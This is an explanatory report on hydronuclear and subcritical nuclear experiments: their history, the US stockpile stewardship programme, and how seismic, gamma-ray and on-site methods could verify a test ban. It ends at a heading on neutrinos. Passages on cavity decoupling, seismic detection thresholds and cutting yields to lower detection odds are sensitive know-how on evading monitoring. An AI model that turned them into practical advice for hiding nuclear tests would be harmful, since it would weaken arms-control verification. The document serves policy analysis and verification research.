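The United States carried out hydronuclear experiments because its weapon designers found a safety problem after they had stopped testing. President Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests on 31 October 1958. By then the laboratories were introducing fusion-boosted primaries, which could be much smaller and lighter. In older bombs, the fissile parts usually sat apart from the explosive until the weapon was armed, so an accident could not bring them together. The compact designs made that separation difficult and sometimes impossible, so designers instead had to show that the fully assembled warhead was one-point safe.

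*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a short history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, describes how confidence in this collapsed. In June 1959 two designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported on their analysis of the last tests before the moratorium. Safety seemed to depend heavily on where in the explosive the detonation began, so a warhead that had passed a test at one point might fail at another. This cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military halted some production and severely restricted how crews could handle the weapons. Redesigning the warheads seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out.

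Los Alamos proposed a way around this in August 1959. The laboratory would first detonate the explosive with too little fissile material for a chain reaction, then repeat the experiment with slightly more each time. The series would stop once instruments detected neutron multiplication, or in any case before the energy release reached an agreed maximum. Designers could judge from the trend whether the real warhead was safe.

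The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wanted assurance that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy". Eisenhower approved it at the end of December, with the yield capped at the equivalent of one pound of TNT, on the grounds that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. Two days earlier he had told the public that the country would continue "laboratory-type experiments", without describing them. His government prepared an announcement but never used it. The programme went almost unnoticed outside Los Alamos until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned it in a memoir in 1976.

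The first experiment took place on 12 January 1960, and eight more followed within a month. By April the laboratory had answered its most urgent questions, and no experiment had released more than about a thousandth of a pound. The laboratory then used the same technique to study how fissile metals behave under extreme pressure, since poor data on this was one reason the safety calculations had been unreliable. Later safety experiments on a warhead about to enter production gave "notably discouraging results", and the largest release was about a hundredth of a pound.

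The largest release came in June 1961, when an experiment on a modified unboosted design produced 0.4 pounds. The National Research Council gives a maximum of 0.01 pounds, apparently because it counted just the safety experiments. It also reports that Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments in all and that the Livermore laboratory carried out 11 in Nevada. The programme ended when the Soviet Union resumed full-scale testing on 1 September 1961.

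Most of this work might well be legal today. Thorn and Westervelt write that only a few of the experiments reached criticality, so they call many experiments "hydronuclear" that others would now call subcritical. The safety experiments released energy equivalent to at most about 4.5 grams of TNT. That is below the practical ceiling for a subcritical test, so one could not tell from their yields which of them reached criticality. The experiment of June 1961 released the equivalent of about 180 grams and was almost certainly supercritical.

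Through the programme, the laboratory found that one warhead in service needed a safer design. It happened to have one that had passed a full nuclear test before the moratorium, so the military could modify its stock. In 1966 an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain, and the explosive in one of its bombs detonated on hitting the ground, scattering plutonium but producing no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that an unmodified bomb would have been over a thousand times more likely to produce a significant nuclear yield. They also argue in their history that a test ban can get a nuclear power into serious trouble, so the figure deserves some caution, but the safety problem was real. The laboratory could specify a safe design for the second warhead but could not confirm that it would work as a weapon, so its introduction had to wait until testing resumed.

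American officials later kept changing the yield they regarded as too small to matter. During the test-ban talks of the late 1970s, the Carter administration decided, after long internal argument, that a treaty should permit hydronuclear experiments with yields up to the equivalent of 100 pounds of TNT. The Clinton administration proposed four pounds and then accepted zero. A government can change a yield limit whenever it wants to do different experiments. The requirement that α stay below zero leaves much less room for this, though it is harder for outsiders to check.

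### Soviet experiments and the Kolba vessels

The Soviet Union started earlier and continued for much longer. *Plutonium Mountain* (Harrell and Hoffman, 2013), an account of the clean-up of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, counts 85 hydronuclear experiments there over 32 years, beginning in 1958. American satellites photographed trailers arriving at a remote part of the site, then crews scraping up the ground nearby and burying it in trenches. Officials in Washington could tell that the Soviets were testing something but learned exactly what only later.

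Russia's atomic energy ministry defined a hydronuclear test as one with a yield below 100 kilograms of TNT, about 50 times the limit the United States has historically used. Viktor Mikhailov, a former minister, classed all experiments with yields under a ton of TNT as "laboratory experiments" and left them out of his catalogue of Soviet nuclear tests. The usual total of 715 Soviet tests matches that catalogue, so it excludes them too.

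The Soviet and American experiments also differed in purpose. The National Research Council cites Russian accounts of about 40 experiments between 1958 and 1963 that measured how plutonium and uranium respond to extreme pressure and temperature, with yields of up to about a kilogram of TNT. American laboratories did a little of this work, but their programme was mainly about safety. In the Soviet Union, very small releases of nuclear energy seem to have been an ordinary part of weapons research, so Russian scientists may have had more reason than Americans to miss these experiments after 1996.

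Soviet crews fired some experiments in the open and others in tunnels. For some they used large steel containers called Kolbas, from the Russian word for a flask. The weapons laboratory VNIIEF designed these to hold the products of an explosion of up to 50 kilograms of TNT, according to *Nuclear Tests Consequences Elimination. “Kolba” Containers Preservation* (2022), from Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center (NNC RK). The limit applies to the chemical explosive and any fission energy combined, so a Kolba could not have held an experiment at the top of the Russian hydronuclear range. Los Alamos had also considered firing inside vessels, but its early attempts failed and it went underground.

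A sealed vessel muffles the blast and keeps radioactive debris out of the air and soil, where monitors might find it. It also keeps the plutonium in one place. When the Soviet Union collapsed, six Kolbas remained at Semipalatinsk, and five of them held nuclear residues. Scavengers stripping the site for copper and rails in two cases broke into vessels that had contained experiments, although Harrell and Hoffman found no evidence that they took any plutonium. Russia and Kazakhstan agreed in 1997 to deal with the Kolbas, and crews had sealed all six in concrete by 2000. The wider operation to secure plutonium at the site took 17 years and cost $150 million.

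### What a state gains by crossing the line

In the best-known assessment of these tests' military value, a National Research Council committee was "unable to identify any significant advantage" for a state that tested at yields below one ton of TNT. The committee accepted that such tests could improve one-point safety, but did not think this would harm American security. Taken alone, the quoted finding suggests that cheating at this level would be pointless.

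But the report also finds that hydronuclear tests could be "of some benefit to Russia" in maintaining or modernising its stockpile. According to its table of what testing offers at each yield, experienced states testing below one ton could validate some unboosted designs and resolve some problems with warheads and design software. These statements are consistent if "significant advantage" means a new threat that would force the United States to respond. The committee was advising Washington on whether it could tolerate undetected cheating, and a test that mattered little to Washington could still be useful to a Russian weapons designer. The range below one ton is also very broad, from an experiment that is barely supercritical to one that releases more than 2,000 times the energy Eisenhower allowed.

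Very small tests are limited because a modern primary depends on boosting, and the conditions for boosting arise only after fission has released considerable energy. Thorn and Westervelt, who defended hydronuclear experiments, concluded from this that such experiments contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of new boosted weapons. The experiments also could not properly assess a stockpiled primary whose performance was in doubt. When the United States resumed testing in 1961, it discovered reliability problems that hydronuclear experiments could not have identified or solved by themselves.

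A state might conduct supercritical tests to save money. A supercritical test produces many more fissions than a subcritical one, and so many more gamma rays for the detectors. That makes it much easier to measure how close the compressed plutonium came to criticality, or how far beyond it went. In their 2023 article, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that Russia and China, if they are conducting such tests at all, may not want to spend as much as the United States, which is spending more than $2 billion on equipment for subcritical experiments in Nevada. They offer this only as a possible motive, and there is no public evidence for it.

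The argument is plausible, but the saving is probably smaller than the comparison implies. Much of the American money pays for an accelerator that takes X-ray images of the plutonium as it implodes, and a supercritical test does not supply those images. Hydronuclear measurements are also not especially precise. Cochran and Paine cite Livermore experts who put the uncertainty in the peak rate of neutron production at "10 percent or worse".

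Cochran and Paine nevertheless argue that hydronuclear tests have military value because they could help designers develop unboosted fission weapons, including very small ones, by giving them an independent check on their calculations. Their main historical example is the Los Alamos experiment of June 1961. They connect it with the W54, a low-yield battlefield warhead that had entered early production that April, and suggest that the laboratory wanted to reassure the armed forces about the warhead's yield. They inferred the connection from the experiment's date and brief published description, since the government had never named the weapon. They also wanted a treaty that banned hydronuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress what such tests could achieve.

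Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. In the 1990s the US Defense Nuclear Agency agreed to buy data from Russian laboratories on how weapon materials behave under pressure, and some of that data came from very low-yield Soviet tests. At the time, American officials were saying that such tests had little value for weapons development. The purchase shows that the results were worth paying for, though it may not show that anyone needed to repeat the tests.

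Some supporters of low-yield testing value it more for keeping weapons experts in practice than for the data. Less than a year into the 1958 moratorium, many of the testing experts at Los Alamos had moved to other work. The hydronuclear programme brought a team back together, which helped when full-scale testing suddenly resumed. Thorn and Westervelt thought that allowing such experiments under a test ban could delay the loss of a country's design skills but not prevent it. Subcritical experiments now give American crews much of the same practice, so the argument is somewhat weaker in the United States.

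The National Research Council describes a more recent worry among some analysts, who expected Russia to develop new low-yield battlefield warheads to make up for its weaker conventional forces. The Council replied that Russia could almost certainly field such weapons from past designs without any new nuclear explosion. Very small tests might give Russian designers more confidence in a modified warhead, but banning them would not stop the programme.

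The benefit of hydronuclear experiments depends heavily on what a state already knows. A country with a long testing record can compare a faint signal with its old results and correct its software accordingly. For a new nuclear programme, a series of such experiments would use up scarce plutonium or enriched uranium. China has conducted far fewer tests than Russia and has no known hydronuclear experience, and the committee could not say what China would gain. A Chinese weapons official told two committee members that China does not conduct such tests.

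The United States seems to have little to gain from hydronuclear experiments. Its laboratories are confident that their present warheads are one-point safe, so the original reason for the experiments no longer applies. The committee thought that X-ray facilities and experiments just below criticality could also reveal signs of ageing in plutonium pits. The directors of the weapons laboratories told the committee that, even if they were free to carry out hydronuclear experiments, they would rather spend the money on computer modelling and the experiments already permitted.

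## How stockpile stewardship replaces explosive tests

An underground nuclear test checked a whole warhead at once. Since 1992 the American weapons laboratories have had to check the parts separately and use computer simulation to judge whether they would still work together. Each year the laboratories' directors must say whether the country needs to resume explosive testing.

### From dismantled warheads to the annual report

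The armed forces regularly send a small sample of each warhead type to the Pantex plant in Texas. Technicians there take the warheads apart and look for corrosion, cracks and chemical breakdown. Engineers fire detonators, run the electronics and test the explosive. Specialists at Los Alamos cut up a few pits. Other parts go into mock weapons for flight tests. At the Tonopah range in Nevada, aircraft drop mock bombs that contain no nuclear material and often no explosive, and instruments inside transmit data, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

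The parts age at different rates. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so crews replace the gas every few years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, but each decay releases a helium nucleus and knocks thousands of atoms out of place. Over decades this damage might change how the metal behaves under compression. To find out sooner, scientists made samples containing extra plutonium-238, which decays nearly 300 times faster. The JASON advisers reviewed the results in 2006 and concluded that most types of pit should last at least a century.

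The laboratories use simulation codes to predict whether a crack found in a warhead would make it fail. The codes calculate the implosion, fission and fusion from physical laws and the measured properties of materials. Scientists check a code by entering the design of a device that exploded before 1992 and comparing the calculated yield with the recorded one.

A code can match an old test and still be wrong. Designers adjusted factors in early codes until the answers came out right, so a code could reproduce a test for the wrong reasons and then fail when a part changed. Don Haynes, who directs the Los Alamos office for Nevada work, writes in the laboratory's magazine that he learned from running codes "how easily they can yield incorrect results". He recommends constraining them with good experimental data, taken as close as possible to real conditions.

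The laboratories then compare margins with uncertainties. A margin is the gap between the performance they expect and the minimum the weapon needs. In an invented warhead, the primary must release 6 kilotons to ignite the secondary and is expected to release 9, so the margin is 3 kilotons. If approximations in the code could make the prediction wrong by 1.2 kilotons, plutonium ageing by 0.8, and differences between individual warheads by 0.6, the total uncertainty is 2.6 kilotons. A ratio of margin to uncertainty above one, as here, is reassuring.

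| Invented case | Expected yield (kt) | Margin (kt) | Uncertainty (kt) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New warhead | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.15 |
| Aged warhead | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.92 |
| Aged warhead, after experiments halve the code's uncertainty | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| The same warhead with fresher boost gas | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 |

The table adds the uncertainties as if every error reduced the margin at the same time. If the errors are independent, a statistician would usually add their squares and take the square root, which gives about 1.6 kilotons instead of 2.6. The aged warhead would then have a ratio of 1.5 and pass without repair or a new experiment. The verdict therefore depends partly on judgement, and it covers only the uncertainties that someone has thought to list.

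The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three weapons laboratories, report these judgements in an annual assessment. President Clinton introduced it in 1995, and Congress later made it law. Each director must state whether the warheads are safe and reliable and whether any problem requires a nuclear test. Another team of experts challenges the findings. The commander of US Strategic Command, who is responsible for the nuclear forces, writes a separate assessment. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass the reports to the president unaltered. No director has yet reported that a problem requires a test.

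### A subcritical experiment in Nevada

Above ground, the laboratories mostly study implosions with substitute metals. To see how explosives compress plutonium itself, they use the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE), nearly 1,000 feet (300 metres) beneath the Nevada desert. According to *Answers from underground*, a Los Alamos magazine article (Gibson, 2025), drillers sank the first shafts in 1968 for a nuclear test that never took place. The site hosted one full-scale explosion, in 1990. Scientists later converted it for subcritical experiments, and it now has almost two miles of tunnels.

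Preparing an experiment can take more than five years, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Chronology of a subcrit* (2025). Designers start with a question about plutonium, decide which measurements would answer it, and build a device to provide them. Workers join the plutonium to the explosive at the Device Assembly Facility, elsewhere on the Nevada National Security Sites (NNSS), the former test site. The laboratory must also provide a written evaluation showing that the device will stay subcritical even if something goes wrong during handling, according to the *NNSS Report for February 2026* (2026) from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal agency.

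A hoist lowers the device to a chamber called a zero room. Crews take it out of its shipping container and may spend several weeks setting up instruments around it. They then put it in a steel vessel strong enough to contain the explosion and its plutonium debris, and seal both the vessel and the room. After a two-minute countdown, the experiment lasts a few microseconds. Crews later entomb the used vessel in a tunnel, which frees the zero room for another experiment.

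Lasers measure the position and speed of the moving surfaces. *A critical crew* (Gibson, 2025) reports that a typical experiment has about ten measuring systems and several hundred channels of data. The main instrument is Cygnus, a pair of X-ray machines in use since 2003. Each sends a short pulse through the device, so scientists get two images from slightly different moments. The images show how far the metal has moved, where it is densest and whether the implosion is symmetrical. Designers compare these measurements with their code's predictions.

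Two images leave most of the implosion unseen. Cygnus is also not powerful enough to image the plutonium in the last stages, when it is most compressed. X-rays cannot directly measure how close the plutonium came to a growing chain reaction. The government is building two machines to fill these gaps.

### What ZEUS and Scorpius will add

ZEUS, the Z-Pinch Experimental Underground System, will measure the chain reaction. A strong pulse of current will squeeze a gas of deuterium and tritium until it releases a burst of neutrons, timed to pass through the plutonium as the explosives compress it. The neutrons will cause fissions that emit gamma rays, and a detector will record how quickly the gamma-ray signal fades. The closer the plutonium is to criticality, the more slowly the signal fades. In the growth-rate equation, ZEUS supplies a large number of initial fissions so that scientists can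 measure α while it is still negative.

Scorpius, an underground electron accelerator about 400 feet (120 metres) long, will take four X-ray images of the last part of the implosion, one with each pulse. Los Alamos staff say it will be able to examine complete weapon assemblies. But an assembly must stay subcritical, so designers have to change something, such as the amount of plutonium or the scale of the device. They then rely on a computer code to work out how the real weapon would differ.

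In March 2023 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons complex, estimated that both machines and the related building work would cost $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion. The estimate appears in *Program Management Improvements Would Benefit U.S. Efforts to Build New Experimental Capabilities* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The estimate is probably out of date. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost overruns across NNSA's major construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023, though that total does not show how much Scorpius contributed.

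NNSA wanted both machines by 2030. The site contractor now plans to start ZEUS in spring 2028, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). As of October 2025, Los Alamos expected Scorpius in the early 2030s, so that machine may miss the original date. Until then, Cygnus remains the only working test bed for subcritical experiments in the United States.

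### How many experiments there have been

The United States carried out its first subcritical experiment under the moratorium in July 1997 and its 34th on 14 May 2024. That averages one every nine or ten months, but the pace has been uneven, with more than two and a half years between the 33rd, in September 2021, and the 34th. NNSA (2024) stated that none of the 34 had produced a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction.

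NNSA does not appear to have announced any experiment in 2025 or 2026, although Los Alamos had planned one for early 2026. It was to be the first in a series of five and would use Cygnus, while the other four would use ZEUS. The designer, Candace Joggerst, said it would test a primary she had designed, so the purpose went beyond checking old warheads. Los Alamos approved a 6-foot steel vessel for an experiment on 3 February, and safety board staff watched "high-hazard nuclear operations" at PULSE around the end of March, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Activity Report* (2026). These facts are consistent with an unannounced 35th experiment, but equally with preparations for one that has been delayed.

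NNSA has said since 2023 that it intends to carry out subcritical experiments more often. It is also telling its safety overseers less about them. DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress in July that NNSA had barred the board's staff from planning meetings for the experiments and had refused to hand over the latest schedule. NNSA said the schedule contained information outside the board's remit.

### The faults under the laboratory

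The safety board's main worry about PULSE is that an earthquake could set off an experiment's explosive before the device is inside its steel vessel. This would scatter plutonium but would not cause a nuclear explosion. Without safety measures, a worker 100 metres away could receive a dose of more than 100 rem, at least 20 times the annual limit for American radiation workers, according to estimates in DNFSB (2024).

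Board staff counted more than 50 places in the tunnels where geologists had mapped faults. The faults have been on record since at least 1989, but nobody has established whether they are active. The site's geologists think they last moved more than 2.6 million years ago. The board's staff found signs that they could have moved more recently, and suggested that a large movement might shift the rock by 17 feet (5 metres) or more. They based that figure on a fault where the rock layers on either side don't line up anywhere within the height of the tunnel. This offset shows that the total movement was large, but it doesn't establish that the movement happened in one earthquake.

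The Energy Department replied in December 2024 that NNSA was planning a closer study and that the faults did not qualify for the national database used to assess earthquake risk. The second point is weak because a fault qualifies only if someone has shown that it moved fairly recently, and nobody has dated these faults. By April 2026 the department had taken no action, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Safety Board Urges Analysis of Extensive Faulting in Underground Nevada Nuclear Lab* (2026). The site contractor had tried unsuccessfully to fund a study from its own research budget, according to DNFSB (2025).

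NNSA also exempted ZEUS from fire-protection rules, and the contractor removed a planned fire-extinguishing system, according to DNFSB's *NNSS Report for January 2026* (2026). The board fears that a fire could set off the explosive and expose workers to airborne plutonium. An accident would also interrupt the stewardship programme, since PULSE is the only place in the country where scientists can conduct subcritical experiments with weapon-scale amounts of plutonium, according to NNSS's *Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE)*.

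### Russian and Chinese programmes

Far less is public about the other two large testing states. Russian officials acknowledged subcritical experiments at Novaya Zemlya in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Russia has not published a regular count like the American one, and outsiders do not know how often it runs these experiments now or what it measures. Western analysts generally believe that Russia rebuilds its warheads more often than the United States does. If so, it has less need for data on old plutonium, though it still has to check that newly made parts work.

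China has disclosed even less. Its weapons scientists have published descriptions of accelerators that take X-ray images of explosions, the same type of machine as Scorpius. With these, China can carry out advanced hydrodynamic experiments, but such experiments can use substitute metals instead of plutonium. The case for a Chinese subcritical programme is mainly inferred from China's circumstances. China has only 45 past tests to check its codes against, maintains and expands its arsenal, and keeps its old test site active. A subcritical programme would make sense under these conditions, but they don't show whether China is conducting subcritical experiments in the site's tunnels.

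### Whether stewardship is enough

Many laboratory scientists say they understand warheads better now than when they could explode them. Joseph Martz, an engineer who joined Los Alamos in the 1980s, told Gibson that testing was "the world's biggest shortcut", because designers could see whether a weapon worked without understanding every detail. Without tests, they had to learn why it worked. The programme does give them much better measurements of plutonium than their predecessors had.

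However, understanding the physics better does not prove that a particular warhead will work. Sceptics argue that small changes accumulate as materials age, suppliers disappear, and refurbishments replace parts with new ones that may differ slightly from the originals. Engineers can show that each change is harmless by itself, but over several decades the warhead becomes less like the version tested in Nevada, and the changes might interact in a way that no computer code predicts.

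Haynes accepts part of this argument. He writes that the parts of a system as complex as a nuclear weapon can interact in unforeseen ways, and that only experiments on the parts together can guard against this. Subcritical experiments test the parts together during the early implosion, but they stop well before boosting. Confidence in boosting and in the secondary therefore still depends on old test records, computer codes and separate work such as laser fusion. An undetected error would matter most in these two stages.

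The reliability problems that appeared when the United States resumed testing in 1961 give the sceptics some support. But boosted primaries were new then, and the laboratories had few tests to compare them with. Today's stockpile consists of designs that the laboratories tested before 1992 and have inspected ever since.

A return to testing would solve less than it seems to. The United States never exploded enough stockpiled weapons to establish their reliability statistically, even when it tested every month. One successful explosion today would confirm that one warhead of one type worked, but would provide little evidence about the others. A failure would be very informative, but the laboratories would still need experiments and codes to find the cause. The worry about accumulated changes is therefore at least as good a reason to keep refurbished warheads close to their tested designs as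 it is to resume testing. Testing becomes more attractive if a government wants to move further from those designs.

Senior officials currently agree with the laboratories that there is no technical need for explosive tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 13 May 2026 that the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile without them, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*. He added that the president might want a test for "other reasons". Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, supported Wright's technical judgement but called testing a multidimensional problem with political aspects. He said that his agency carries out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. Nearly all of these must be tests on parts and materials, since there have been so few subcritical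 experiments. TASS is a Russian state agency, but *Wright* (2026), in the American trade publication ExchangeMonitor, reports the same position.

Wright was less definite about the future at the White House, where he told reporters that officials were still discussing nuclear tests but had no specific plan, according to Fakti.bg's *US considering nuclear tests to maintain advantage*. He also said that the laboratories could test everything in a weapon very well except its radioactive components. Those components include the pit, which is the part that subcritical experiments exist to study.

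The United States could also lose a technical advantage by testing for political reasons. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the opportunity to catch up. China, with its short testing record, would probably gain most from new data.

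## What seismic, gamma-ray and neutrino measurements can reveal

Stewardship experiments take place in sealed chambers deep underground, which foreign inspectors have no right to enter. Other governments have to rely on signals they can detect from outside, usually ground vibrations and sometimes traces of radioactive gas. These signals make it hard to hide a nuclear test of more than about a kiloton. But an experiment in a steel vessel gives off almost nothing that a distant station could record, so checking one would require instruments close to the vessel.

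### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The International Monitoring System will have 321 stations when complete. Of these, 170 record seismic waves, 80 sample the air for radioactive material, 60 record very low-frequency sound and 11 record sound in the oceans. The seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests, but they also record many earthquakes and mine explosions. According to the National Research Council, seismologists document more than 600 earthquakes a day, and mines use several million tons of explosives a year.

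An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions. This produces strong P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and reach a seismometer first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and more of the energy goes into S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side and travel about 60 per cent as fast as P-waves. A shallow earthquake also sends stronger waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion with P-waves of the same size.

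For large, distant events, analysts compare the P-waves with the surface waves. The surface waves of a small event are too weak to detect above the background noise, so analysts instead compare P-waves with S-waves at high frequencies, using stations within about 1,600 kilometres. This method can identify explosions as small as a few tons. An event more than ten kilometres down is almost certainly natural. Mine operators usually fire their charges in a rapid sequence, which produces a different seismic record from a single blast.

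Seismic waves do not show whether an explosion was nuclear. The best remote evidence is radioactive xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can seep up through cracks in the rock for weeks after a test. Reactors that make medical isotopes also release it, so a few readings each year look suspicious when no test has taken place. The CTBTO distributes the data, but under the treaty, member states decide what an event was.

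### Detection thresholds and decoupling

Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude, in which each whole step means waves ten times as large. For a small explosion in hard rock, in a region where seismic waves travel well, the National Research Council uses the formula

m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. In 2007 the network had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.4 in Asia, Europe or North Africa. The formula turns this into 0.09 kilotons, or 90 tons, which matches the usual figure of about 100 tons. In places such as Iran, where the rock weakens the waves more, the same magnitude corresponds to about 220 tons.

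Regional stations lower the detection threshold to around 20 tons in many areas, and to between 5 and 15 tons at Novaya Zemlya, where the United States and Norway have worked together on monitoring. A test at these yields would be detected nine times out of ten, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to stay well below them. To reduce the chance of detection to one in ten, it would have to cut the yield by a factor of about three. Even then, a state that carried out three such tests would have only a 73 per cent chance of hiding them all.

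The most serious way to evade seismic monitoring is decoupling, setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary test, the device sits tightly against the rock, and the shock crushes and cracks the rock. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure on its walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back. Most of the energy then heats and compresses the gas inside, and the waves that travel outwards are much weaker. Making the cavity even larger does not weaken them further.

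The decoupling factor is an explosion's true yield divided by the yield estimated from its seismic waves. The highest documented factor is 70, from the American test Sterling in 1966, according to the National Research Council. Sterling had a yield of 380 tons in a salt cavity left by an earlier 5.3-kiloton explosion, and its seismic waves matched those of an ordinary explosion of 5.4 tons. A larger Soviet test in salt in 1976 had a factor of only 10 to 20. No decoupled nuclear explosion in hard rock was known when the council's committee reported in 2012, so the committee assumed a factor of 20 to 40 based on chemical explosions of up to about ten tons.

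| Stations used | Magnitude with 90 per cent chance of detection | Ordinary explosion | Decoupled in hard rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network, whole world | 3.8 | 200 tons | 4–9 kilotons |
| International network, Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America | 3.4 | 90 tons | 1.7–3.6 kilotons |
| Regional networks | 2.8 | 20 tons | 0.4–0.9 kilotons |

Cheating is harder than the last column suggests. The volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield, and a larger cavity has to be deeper to hold the gas and is more likely to collapse. Without the intense heating of an ordinary test, radioactive gas escapes more easily through cracks. Decoupling also muffles high frequencies less than low ones, which helps nearby stations detect the test. The committee concluded that a cheater could hope to hide at most a few hundred tons at a well-monitored site. New types of advanced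 warhead would probably need several multi-kiloton tests, which the network would likely detect.

The United States is still collecting data on decoupling. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel, at the former Nevada test site, to get better at detecting low-yield and especially decoupled nuclear explosions. NNSA (2026) announced that researchers had recorded ground motion with seismometers and accelerometers, and had also used infrasound, electromagnetic and weather sensors. They added radioactive tracers and took samples to follow them. The agency plans to use the results to check its models and refine its detection algorithms.

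The timing was also political, since NNSA linked the experiment to its claim that China had carried out a decoupled test in June 2020, which China has called "entirely unfounded" (Singh 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). But the gap in knowledge is real, and the committee had recommended more research on decoupling 14 years earlier. A chemical charge is an imperfect substitute for a nuclear device, which releases its energy from a much smaller volume. The experiment can improve models of how waves and gas move through the rock, but it cannot fully settle how well a cavity would muffle a nuclear explosion.

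### Experiments inside a steel vessel

The smallest nuclear tests are far below all of these thresholds. A hydronuclear yield of 2 kilograms of TNT is 2,500 times smaller than the 5 tons that seismologists can detect at the best-monitored test site. More sensitive stations would not solve the problem, because permitted experiments shake the ground with chemical explosive too, and the explosive in a hydronuclear test may release more energy than the fission does. A sealed vessel also keeps the xenon in. The National Research Council called hydronuclear tests "essentially impossible to detect by any known remote techniques".

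On-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force, and each could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. The team would look for radioactive xenon and for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock. Traces of these gases might in theory seep out for more than 300 days. Such searches are better suited to a suspected underground blast than to a contained experiment. The committee thought that even with persistent monitoring at the site, it might be hard to distinguish a hydronuclear test from a subcritical one, so inspectors would probably need access to the vessel.

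### Gamma rays from the debris

When plutonium fissions, it leaves dozens of radioactive isotopes inside the vessel, many of which emit gamma rays at characteristic energies for months afterwards. Some of these rays pass through the steel. A germanium detector outside can sort them by energy, producing a spectrum in which each isotope appears as one or more peaks. Plutonium that did not fission produces its own peaks.

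The height of a peak depends partly on where the debris landed, which inspectors cannot see. They can largely cancel this effect by dividing a fission-product peak by a plutonium peak, provided both materials spread through the vessel in the same way. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues derive an expression for this ratio in their April 2026 paper, *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*. In simplified form it is

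R = C × S × D × (r₀ + kY/m)

R is the measured ratio, Y is the yield and m is the mass of plutonium. C and k are known from nuclear data. S corrects for steel absorbing gamma rays of some energies more than others, and D corrects for the decay of the fission product since the test. The term r₀ accounts for fission products already in the plutonium before the test.

R rises steadily with the yield, but inspectors might not know S, D, r₀ or m. For example, a yield of 1 kilogram of TNT in 1 kilogram of plutonium adds exactly as much to the ratio as 2 kilograms of TNT in 2 kilograms of plutonium. Using many peaks at once helps, because isotopes decay at different rates and steel blocks a different share of the gamma rays at each energy. The pattern of peaks therefore contains clues about the age of the debris and the thickness of the wall.

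The researchers used XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many decision trees, to train a computer model to read that pattern. They simulated 1.32 million cases by combining 1,000 yields between 0.1 milligrams and a ton of TNT with 11 intervals since the test (from a month to a year), six wall thicknesses, ten plutonium masses and two initial plutonium shapes. Five measuring times and ten versions with random noise raised the total to 66 million spectra. From each spectrum, they calculated 82 ratios of a fission-product peak to the same plutonium peak, and trained the model on them.

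The model classified yields as above or below 1 kilogram with more than 95 per cent accuracy, even for yields only 100 grams from the threshold. When it estimated yields between 1 gram and 100 kilograms, its average error was 12.4 per cent. It performed best between about 100 grams and 1 kilogram, because the signal from fission products is too faint in smaller tests and masks the plutonium peak in larger ones.

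Inspectors would also care about the direction of the errors. With a threshold of 10 kilograms, the model wrongly classified 2 per cent of tests at 13 kilograms as compliant and 13 per cent of tests at 9 kilograms as violations. False accusations at that rate could do serious diplomatic damage, though inspectors could reduce the risk by accusing a state only when the estimate was well above the threshold.

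These results come entirely from simulation. Nobody has tried the trained model on a vessel from a real test, and the researchers do not expect data from such tests to be readily available. They kept the noisy copies of each spectrum together when they divided the data for training and checking, which avoids one common way of inflating a score, but both sets came from the same simulations. The model did much worse outside the range of conditions it had trained on, and a state trying to deceive inspectors might choose such conditions. The researchers also dropped every spectrum in which the plutonium peak was undetectable, including a quarter of those with the smallest mass of plutonium. The study therefore shows that the method is promising, but does not establish how accurate it would be at a test site.

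The method also needs the host state's cooperation. In their 2023 article, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues point out that it would be of little use if a state kept an experiment secret or buried the vessel before anyone could measure it. The host would have to preserve each vessel and let inspectors bring a detector up to it. In the simulations, the detector stood 20 centimetres from the steel, usually for 24 hours. A state that considers its exact yields secret might accept a device that reported only whether the yield was above or below a threshold.

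Even a perfect measurement of the spectrum would leave the legal question partly open, because no peak or ratio separately shows whether the growth rate α rose above zero. The growth rate affects the spectrum only through the total number of fissions.

### What neutrinos can rule out

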